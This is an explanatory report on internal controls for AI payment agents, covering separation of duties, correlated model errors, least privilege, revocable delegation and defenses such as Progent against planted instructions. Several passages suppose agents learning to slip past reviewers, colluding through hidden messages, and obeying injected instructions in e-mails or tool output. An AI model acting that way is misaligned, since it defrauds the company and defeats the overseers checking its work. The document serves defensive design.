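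Two copies of one AI model that see the same invoice and the same instructions are probably close to the bottom row of the table, though not exactly on it. A model can give different answers on different runs, so the second copy will catch some random errors. But if a style of forged invoice or a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's e-mail reliably deceives the model, it will deceive both copies. Calling one copy "the preparer" and the other "the auditor" changes their prompts but not their training.

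Using a different model helps only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models that shared a developer or architecture, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

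That last result is the most worrying for a company choosing a reviewer, because it would naturally choose two of the best models. The study covers models from 2025 and earlier, and today's are much more accurate, but its results give no reason to expect that better models' mistakes will be more independent. The study also used multiple-choice questions, so its numbers may not apply to checking payments.

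The 60% figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while ρ affects how often both are wrong. Both numbers matter if a company compares two models' answers and investigates only when they differ. Suppose each model puts 10% of invoices in the wrong category, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Both will be wrong on 2.8% of invoices. If they choose the same wrong category in 60% of those cases, about 1.7% of all invoices will be miscategorized without being investigated.

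COSO's suggestions for checking AI output include comparison between independent models, comparison with a fixed algorithm, human review, tests on known cases and monitoring for unusual results. We would generally prefer a fixed algorithm where one is available. A simple program that checks whether the bank account on an invoice matches the one on file can't interpret the invoice, but persuasive wording won't change its result.

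A human check is only as independent as the evidence the reviewer uses. COSO gives the example of an AI system that matches accounting entries to their supporting documents. A manager might approve the entries using only the AI's output, or someone might repeat the matching for at least a sample and record the result. Only the person who repeats the matching can discover a false match. The manager who signs the assistant's payment list without opening an invoice also relies only on the assistant's output, even though the log shows two people.

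### A trader who knew how the checks worked

The calculation assumes that the correlation between the checkers' failures is fixed. Someone who knows how the checkers work can raise it by choosing a form of misconduct that all of them will miss. This happened at Société Générale, where duties were officially separate.

Jérôme Kerviel, the employee who had moved from monitoring trades to making them, built up large bets on stock-market indices and entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction, so that the bank's total risk appeared small. He knew when colleagues would ask the other party to confirm a trade, so he chose fictitious trades that did not need confirmation for some time and cancelled or replaced them before anyone asked. His position was worth around €50 billion when the bank discovered it in January 2008, and closing it led to the loss of €4.9 billion ($7.2 billion).

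The bank's internal inspectors reported that May that control staff had generally followed their procedures. More than 70 alerts had concerned his trades, but staff tended to accept his explanations, some of which he supported with forged e-mails. Different people dealt with different alerts and did not put them together. They checked whether each trade had an explanation, but not whether the explanations as a whole could be true.

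Revoking the access he kept from his earlier job would not have taken away what he learned there. A bank can't reasonably ban people from moving between control work and trading, because experience of both is valuable. But it can change when it runs its checks and have someone in another department confirm large trades directly with the other party. It can also check totals that are hard to falsify, such as the cash a trader needs to support a position. Leeson's position at Barings also required huge amounts of cash, so this check could have exposed both men.

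An AI agent could learn to get past a reviewer in a similar way without intending to deceive anyone. If its training rewards finishing tasks and a reviewer blocks some methods, the agent may come to favour methods the reviewer tends to miss. Testing the reviewer on examples written by people might not reveal this, so a company would also have to examine a sample of the actions the reviewer allowed.

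### Collusion and management override

Two people can defeat a division of duties by colluding. COSO and GAO acknowledge that separation can't prevent this, but it still makes fraud harder because a thief needs an accomplice. The thief has to approach someone who may refuse or report the request, share the money, and rely on that person's silence for years. These obstacles are smaller between close friends or relatives, and between two clerks who have already done each other small favours.

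The obstacles to collusion between people may hardly exist between AI agents. Two programs have no money to divide or friendship to risk, and one may just do what the other asks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists among possible failures agents that evade monitoring by hiding messages in ordinary-looking communication. A company can reduce the opportunity for collusion by giving the reviewing agent the original invoice and the bank's records and blocking messages from the agent it is checking, though the invoice itself could still contain a message.

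*Management override* is a different problem, because one senior person can bypass the division of duties alone. A finance director might tell a clerk to skip the usual approval for an urgent payment, and the clerk may not feel able to refuse. Override doesn't always involve fraud, but if directors can skip a control whenever they are in a hurry, it mainly limits junior staff.

GAO recommends separating duties partly to reduce this risk, but accepts that collusion makes it impossible to remove the risk completely. The separation has to include the director, because a director who can also change the approval settings and delete the log holds all the duties that matter. A company can give the log to someone outside the director's department and have the bank require a second approver. GAO also describes separate reporting lines, such as hotlines, that staff can use when the normal ones are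 compromised, so that a clerk who receives such an instruction has someone else to tell.

Whoever controls an AI agent's settings may be able to bypass the people meant to check its work. COSO describes an agent that reconciles accounts and posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in a match is above a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. People review the rest. Someone who could lower the threshold without anyone else's approval could let more entries skip that review, so in COSO's example several people must approve each change, and the company records the change and checks a sample of entries afterwards. The confidence score is the model's own estimate, so the company also has to test how often confident matches are wrong.

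### Delay and diluted responsibility

Every extra approval takes time, and the experiment with Punjab's procurement officers showed that a slow or self-interested monitor can cost more than the monitoring saves. The added time and expense depend on how many transactions the company checks twice.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a year and 100 of them are faulty. If one check misses 2% of the faulty payments, 2 get through, and at an average of $2,000 each the company loses $4,000. A second check of every payment, at $3 each, would cost $30,000, which is more than the loss it could prevent. But if 300 large or unusual payments account for three-quarters of the expected loss, checking only those again would cost $900. With a correlation of 0.2 between the two checks' misses, it would prevent about $2,350 in losses. The calculation leaves out deterrence, which could make wider checking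 worthwhile if staff know that small payments don't get a second check.

Automatic rules can make many of the easy decisions, so that people spend their time on the exceptions. In an example from COSO, a system compares the unit price on an invoice with the price on the purchase order. It approves the invoice if the difference is within a set tolerance and otherwise flags it for investigation. Someone who learns the tolerance could still keep the difference just below it, so the company should also check whether one supplier's invoices keep landing near the limit.

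Splitting a task can also make everyone less careful. The manager may assume that the reconciler will catch any mistake, while the reconciler assumes that the manager already has. In Aghion and Tirole's model, two partners who share the profit can together check less than one owner would. Under the formula for two checkers, two independent checks that each miss 14% of faulty invoices are no better than one careful check that misses 2%. If the checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.2, the same is true when each misses about 8%.

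The best way to keep people from relying on each other's checks is probably to have each person check something different. The manager could confirm that the company wants to pay these suppliers this week, while the reconciler confirms that the money went to the accounts on file. After a mistake, it is then clear whose check was missed. COSO also recommends that each AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is responsible for what it does. Without an owner, the people who configured the tool, supplied its data and approved its output can each reasonably blame the others.

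### When there are too few people to divide the work

A company with one bookkeeper can't give four duties to four people. COSO and GAO both allow for this and ask management to find alternatives, which accountants call *compensating controls*. These leave the dangerous combination of duties in place but make it more likely that someone else will notice its misuse.

If the company in COSO's example can't avoid giving the salesperson access to the price list, someone unrelated to sales can regularly review which prices the salesperson changed and why. In the payments job, the owner could get the bank statements directly from the bank, read a list of every change to suppliers' bank details, and call a few suppliers to ask what they received. These checks don't require another employee, but the owner has to do them every month.

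A random sample is useful because the bookkeeper can't predict which payments will be checked. Suppose the company makes 200 payments a month, and the owner traces 20 of them back to the original order. If the bookkeeper steals through one payment a month, the owner has a 10% chance of choosing it in any month and a 72% chance of choosing at least one over a year. Reviewing only payments above $5,000 might cover more of the money, but a bookkeeper who knew the limit could avoid review by stealing $4,900 at a time. The owner could review all the large payments and a random selection of the small ones.

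These figures also show the weakness of checking afterwards. Eleven of the twelve payments could already have gone before the owner found one, and the calculation assumes that the owner recognises a false payment on seeing it. GAO therefore tells managers to consider preventive controls first and, where they can't use one, to make the later checks stronger and faster. If a bookkeeper can change bank details, the bank could alert the owner whenever the company pays a new account and hold the payment until the next day, giving the owner time to stop it. The bookkeeper could still do the rest of the job alone.

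Replacing the bookkeeper with software makes some duties easier to divide. A small company that couldn't afford four employees can afford three separate program accounts, one to prepare payments, another to record them and a third to reconcile them with the bank's data. The owner can keep the right to release money. But if the same technician sets up all three accounts, or if one model runs behind all of them, the duties are much less separate than they appear. The owner should still get the bank statement directly from the bank.

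## How to limit delegated access and take it back

Giving each program its own account achieves little if every account can do everything. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the rule of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the privileges its job requires, and gives practical reasons for it. A program with few privileges does less damage when it makes a mistake and has fewer ways to interfere with other programs. If someone misuses a privilege, investigators also have fewer programs to examine.

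Miller and Shapiro note that the rule could mean least permission or least reach, and they argue that reach is what matters. Suppose a company could either let the payments assistant log in to the bank or let it send requests to a small program that pays only known suppliers. Each option adds one permission, but the second gives the assistant far less reach. A company can set only permissions directly, so before granting one it should ask what the holder could bring about with it.

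Limits on delegated access should also cover how long it lasts. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each action correctly and maintaining least privilege for as long as a grant lasts. A payments program could make every payment properly but keep its payment access for months after the last invoice.

### From identity to expiry

Each agent needs its own identity so that the company can withdraw its access separately. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a named owner and a written purpose. The identity stays the same for as long as the agent exists, while the company adds and removes extra rights as the work requires. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that an agent shouldn't impersonate its user and should be able to act only when a user has delegated authority to it. The log would then show that the payments program acted for the manager, not just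 her name.

Surapani and colleagues list five things to limit when tying an agent's rights to a task: which tools the agent can see, which ones it can use (only those the current step needs), the details of each call, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent may receive. For payments, the details of the call matter most, because they include the recipient and the amount.

Common software for building agents leaves the developer to authorise individual tool calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools an agent has, but they don't authorise each call based on its details. An agent with a payment tool could therefore pay anyone the tool accepts, unless the developer or the payment service adds a check.

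Checking an agent's privileges against the task it is doing seems practical. *SkillScope* (2026) found excessive privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 published skills (written guides for agents). In tests, its constraints reduced excessive actions by 89%, and the agents could still complete legitimate tasks.

The idea that access should expire by default follows from another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. If a grant has an end date and everyone forgets about it, the access ends, and people soon notice. But if renewing it takes one click, people will probably approve the renewal with as little thought as any other routine request.

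### Narrowing, checking and switching off

An agent that delegates work should pass on no more access than it has itself. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that limits access for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output, which might contain malicious instructions. Sub-agents can receive only rights within that limit. But the delegating agent proposes how much access each sub-agent should get, so the limit wouldn't stop a careless agent from passing on everything it has.

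Saltzer and Schroeder also want the system to check every access. They are wary of reusing an earlier result for speed, because the rights may have changed since. Microsoft applies this to agents by advising that each service make its own check, even if the coordinating program has already made one.

A fresh check helps only if the manager can change its result. The forwarding program that Redell described in 1974 gives her a way to do so. In outline, it works like this:

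```
make_forwarder(target):
    forwarder(request): if target is set, send request to target
                        otherwise, refuse
    revoker():          clear target
    return forwarder, revoker
```

The forwarder and the revoker share one variable, *target*, which here refers to the payment service. The manager gives the forwarder to the assistant and keeps the revoker. When she uses the revoker, it empties the variable, so every later request fails. If the assistant has passed the forwarder to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's requests fail too, even if she didn't know the sub-agent existed. A forwarder can also filter requests, for example by refusing any payment above $500.

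Miller and Shapiro note that revoking access through a forwarder works only if the target does not give its users direct access to itself. If the payment service answered a request with a private link for next time, the assistant could use it to bypass the forwarder. Revocation also can't undo a payment or erase what the assistant has already read.

### A delegation chain

Suppose the manager lets the assistant pay known suppliers up to $500 per payment until Friday. The assistant gives a sub-agent the job of paying one haulage firm, up to $200 per payment, and doesn't mention an end date.

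| Limit | Manager to assistant | Assistant to sub-agent | What the sub-agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | any known supplier | the haulage firm | the haulage firm |
| Largest payment | $500 | $200 | $200 |
| End date | Friday | none given | Friday |

Let *M* be the set of payments the manager allows and *D* the set the assistant's instruction allows. The sub-agent's rights are the payments in both:

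$$R_{\text{sub}} = M \cap D$$

If the assistant had written "$800 until next Monday", the sub-agent could still pay only $500 at a time and only until Friday. If the manager removed the haulage firm from the list of known suppliers, the sub-agent could no longer pay anyone.

These limits depend on accurate records, so the company also has to remove the assistant's leftover permission to change suppliers' bank details.

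Suppose the manager revokes the delegation on Wednesday by switching off her forwarder. This stops both agents at once if the sub-agent's forwarder sends requests through the assistant's, and the assistant's sends them through hers. The assistant can also switch off its own forwarder, which stops only the sub-agent.

The result can differ if the sub-agent has a separate access token, a digital pass that lists what its holder may do. Ibrahim and Li point out that such a token's contents stay fixed once a system has issued it. The sub-agent could therefore keep making payments until Friday unless the payment service also checks whether the manager's delegation is still valid.

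An agent may also have rights from more than one person. If the purchasing manager has separately allowed the sub-agent to pay for fuel, it keeps that right when the payments manager withdraws its other rights, because the fuel right never depended on the payments manager. Each chain of delegation grants only what every link in it allows, but the sub-agent can use the rights from all its chains. To shut the sub-agent down completely, the company has to disable its identity.

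Some payments will already be waiting in a queue when an agent's authority is reduced. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* handles this by giving each state of the agent's authority a version number. In its example, a system approves an order under version 41. The agent's limits then shrink before the order goes out, which creates version 42. The final check refuses the order because it was approved under version 41, and the agent has to seek approval again.

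Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that when someone's access is revoked partway through a job, letting them finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may cause serious disruption. For payments, a reasonable compromise is to block those that haven't gone out but still let the program record those that have, since otherwise the accounts would be wrong.

Revocation is weaker outside the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* stresses that an organisation can control every agent only while it governs all of them. If the sub-agent has sent an order to the haulage firm's own agent, the manager can close her payment service, but the firm's agent will still have the order, so somebody also has to call the firm.

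Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling an agent and replacing its credentials. A company that first tries this during an incident may discover that a nightly job depends on the same login.

### Limits on the total

A limit on each payment doesn't restrict how many payments an agent can make. A sub-agent stuck in a loop could send the haulage firm $10,000 before Friday in 50 payments of $200, and every payment would pass the check. An agent could also split a $2,000 invoice into ten parts so that each one passes.

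The manager therefore needs a limit on the total, say $1,000 for the week, and the assistant might set $400 for the sub-agent. But if the assistant creates five sub-agents with $400 each, they could spend $2,000 between them, although each has less than half of the manager's limit. To prevent this, every payment has to count against all the budgets above it. Let *S*ⱼ be what a party *j* and everyone below it have already spent, and *B*ⱼ that party's budget. A payment of *x* can go ahead only if, for every party on the chain:

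$$S_j + x \le B_j$$

Suppose the assistant and its other sub-agents have spent $700. The haulage sub-agent's first $200 payment goes through, bringing the total to $900. A second $200 payment would bring the total to $1,100, so the system refuses it, even though the sub-agent has spent only half of its own $400.

If $200 remains in a budget and two sub-agents check it at the same moment, each could find enough money for its own payment and together they could overspend. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the amount of each payment before sending it, then release the amount if the payment fails.

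The same reasoning applies to information. An agent allowed to read one supplier's contract at a time can copy all of them if nothing limits how many it opens.

### Four designs for AI agents

Recent designs automate different parts of this work.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call an agent makes, including the details of the call, against written rules. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate logic program tests whether each change would allow anything the old rules refused. If it would, someone has to approve the change. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

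Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second test, ASB. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These agents used GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks even without Progent, the share fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

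In the main tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion of the rules, so the improvement came from the rules the model wrote, not from refused changes. Refusing all expansions blocked slightly more attacks, but it stops an agent from finishing a task that turns out to need another tool. No attacks succeeded with manual approval, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject dangerous changes. Real reviewers are unlikely to do so well, judging by Anthropic's test with planted commands.

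*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on its rules being correct and complete. It also warns that malicious text in a tool's output could lead the system to loosen those rules. The approval step guards against this loosening only if the approver sometimes refuses.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) limits the permissions an agent gets from services such as Gmail. These services bundle operations into *scopes*, and several scopes may allow the same operation, as happens with 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. Choosing the narrowest scope for each step therefore doesn't always give the smallest set overall. MiniScope gives each scope a weight that increases with the number of operations it allows, then finds the set that covers the agent's plan with the lowest total weight. The user can grant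 the set once, for the session or permanently, and session grants expire when the session ends.

Using the same calculation, Zhu and colleagues found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 were enough. MiniScope's measure is crude because it counts reading a message the same as deleting one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* also notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer.

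MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took in tests with generated requests to ten real applications. But in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the type of user.

Ibrahim and Li's design fits the delegation chain best. It stores users, agents, resources and delegations as a graph and allows an action only if the necessary relationships and conditions hold at that moment. A condition might be that the agent is on the company's network or that the delegation is less than ten seconds old. A company can add these rules without rewriting its existing ones. Ibrahim and Li support the design with proofs and with measurements of how much checking time it adds on large artificial examples. These are good evidence that the mechanism works as specified, but they can't show whether managers would choose sensible limits.

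*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* also proposes reducing an agent's authority when the evidence for trusting it no longer applies. For example, a company might have tested a trading agent only in calm markets. If markets become turbulent, the authorization system could lower the agent's limits or let it only make recommendations, even though nobody has changed the agent or the policy. The paper tests scripted scenarios in one simulated trading system and doesn't claim that the results extend to other fields.

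| Design | What it checks | Tested on | What could still go wrong in the payments job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The tool and details of each call | Simulated attacks in two test sets | The model writes a rule that allows too much |
| MiniScope | Whether the agent has the scope a call needs | Generated requests to ten applications | The agent has the right scope but pays the wrong supplier |
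| Ibrahim and Li's design | The delegation chain and its conditions | Proofs and speed tests | The manager sets her limits too high |
| Assurance-conditioned authorization | Whether the evidence for the agent's authority still applies | Scenarios in one simulated trading system | Nobody records that the invoices have changed |

Nobody can rank the four from these results, because each test measured something different. Surapani and colleagues say the field has no agreed criteria, and recommend measuring wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Progent has the best evidence on attacks, but its multi-agent test applied one set of limits to the whole group, so it didn't test narrowing access from one agent to the next.

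### Unforeseen needs and emergency access

Least privilege requires knowing what a task needs before it starts, but an agent often learns this only while doing it. In Progent's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an e-mail from Alice, so nobody can specify all the permissions until the agent has read the e-mail.

The usual advice is to grant little access at first and expand it on request. This works if expansions are rare enough for someone to consider each one. On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6% of Progent's rule changes were expansions, which is encouraging, but real work may be less predictable than test tasks. Ibrahim and Li suggest limiting which resources an agent can touch instead of trying to list every action in advance.

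Some needs are too urgent for the normal process. Suppose the haulage firm threatens to stop deliveries on Friday afternoon unless it receives $3,000, and the manager is on a plane. The company could let a clerk open emergency access by entering a reason, with an immediate alert to the finance director. The access would last an hour and allow payments to one supplier, up to $3,000 in total. On Monday, someone other than the clerk would compare the payment with the stated reason. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term *prescript* for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, and explain that such a rule creates an opportunity for human judgement and discourages abuse.

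Logging reveals abuse but doesn't prevent it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare logging to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the owner will see the damage. They warn that a clever attacker on a computer may be able to erase the traces, so whoever uses the emergency access must not be able to edit its log.

A later review also deters a clerk more than a software agent, which has no job or reputation to lose. An agent should therefore be able to request emergency access but not grant it. The person who grants it should call the supplier on a known number, because a thief can easily write an urgent e-mail. If the company needs emergency access every week, its ordinary limits are too tight.

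### When people switch the limits off

Tight limits can backfire if they annoy people into switching them off, and many Claude Code sessions ran without permission checks. In MiniScope's simulation, a user who chose "always allow" every time saw only the first few permission requests, and the agent then kept every permission it had needed.

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be easy enough that people use it routinely, and to match the way people think about their own goals. A manager thinks in terms of suppliers and amounts, so "up to $500 to known suppliers until Friday" is a limit she can set and check. She would probably make mistakes if she had to choose among 50 operations with technical names.

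Broader groups of permissions mean fewer interruptions but allow more misuse within each group. A company can soften this trade-off with two layers of limits. In Progent, an organisation can set fixed rules that a user's rules can't override. The company could forbid all payments to new accounts and let the manager relax the other limits. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks need stricter safeguards than reversible ones, which is a sensible way to decide which rules should be fixed.

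### Influence through advice

Limits on an agent's access don't stop it from giving or following bad advice. Shi and colleagues left two AgentDojo attacks out of their evaluation of Progent. In both, planted text leads the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel. They reasoned that anyone who controls the information could mislead a person in the same way. That is a fair limit on Progent's purpose, but a supplier could do much the same thing by getting the payments program to pay it first, and every payment would be within the rules.

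Limits on an agent's access cap the damage when the agent itself acts on bad advice, but not when a manager acts on it, because she uses her own rights. A program with a $1,000 budget can pay at most $1,000 to the wrong supplier, but even a program with no access to the bank could lead her to release $50,000.

The company could instead let the manager release up to $5,000 a week on the program's list alone, and require evidence from another source, such as the warehouse's delivery records, for anything above that. She may still follow the program's advice every time, but she would have seen evidence the program didn't write before releasing anything over the limit.
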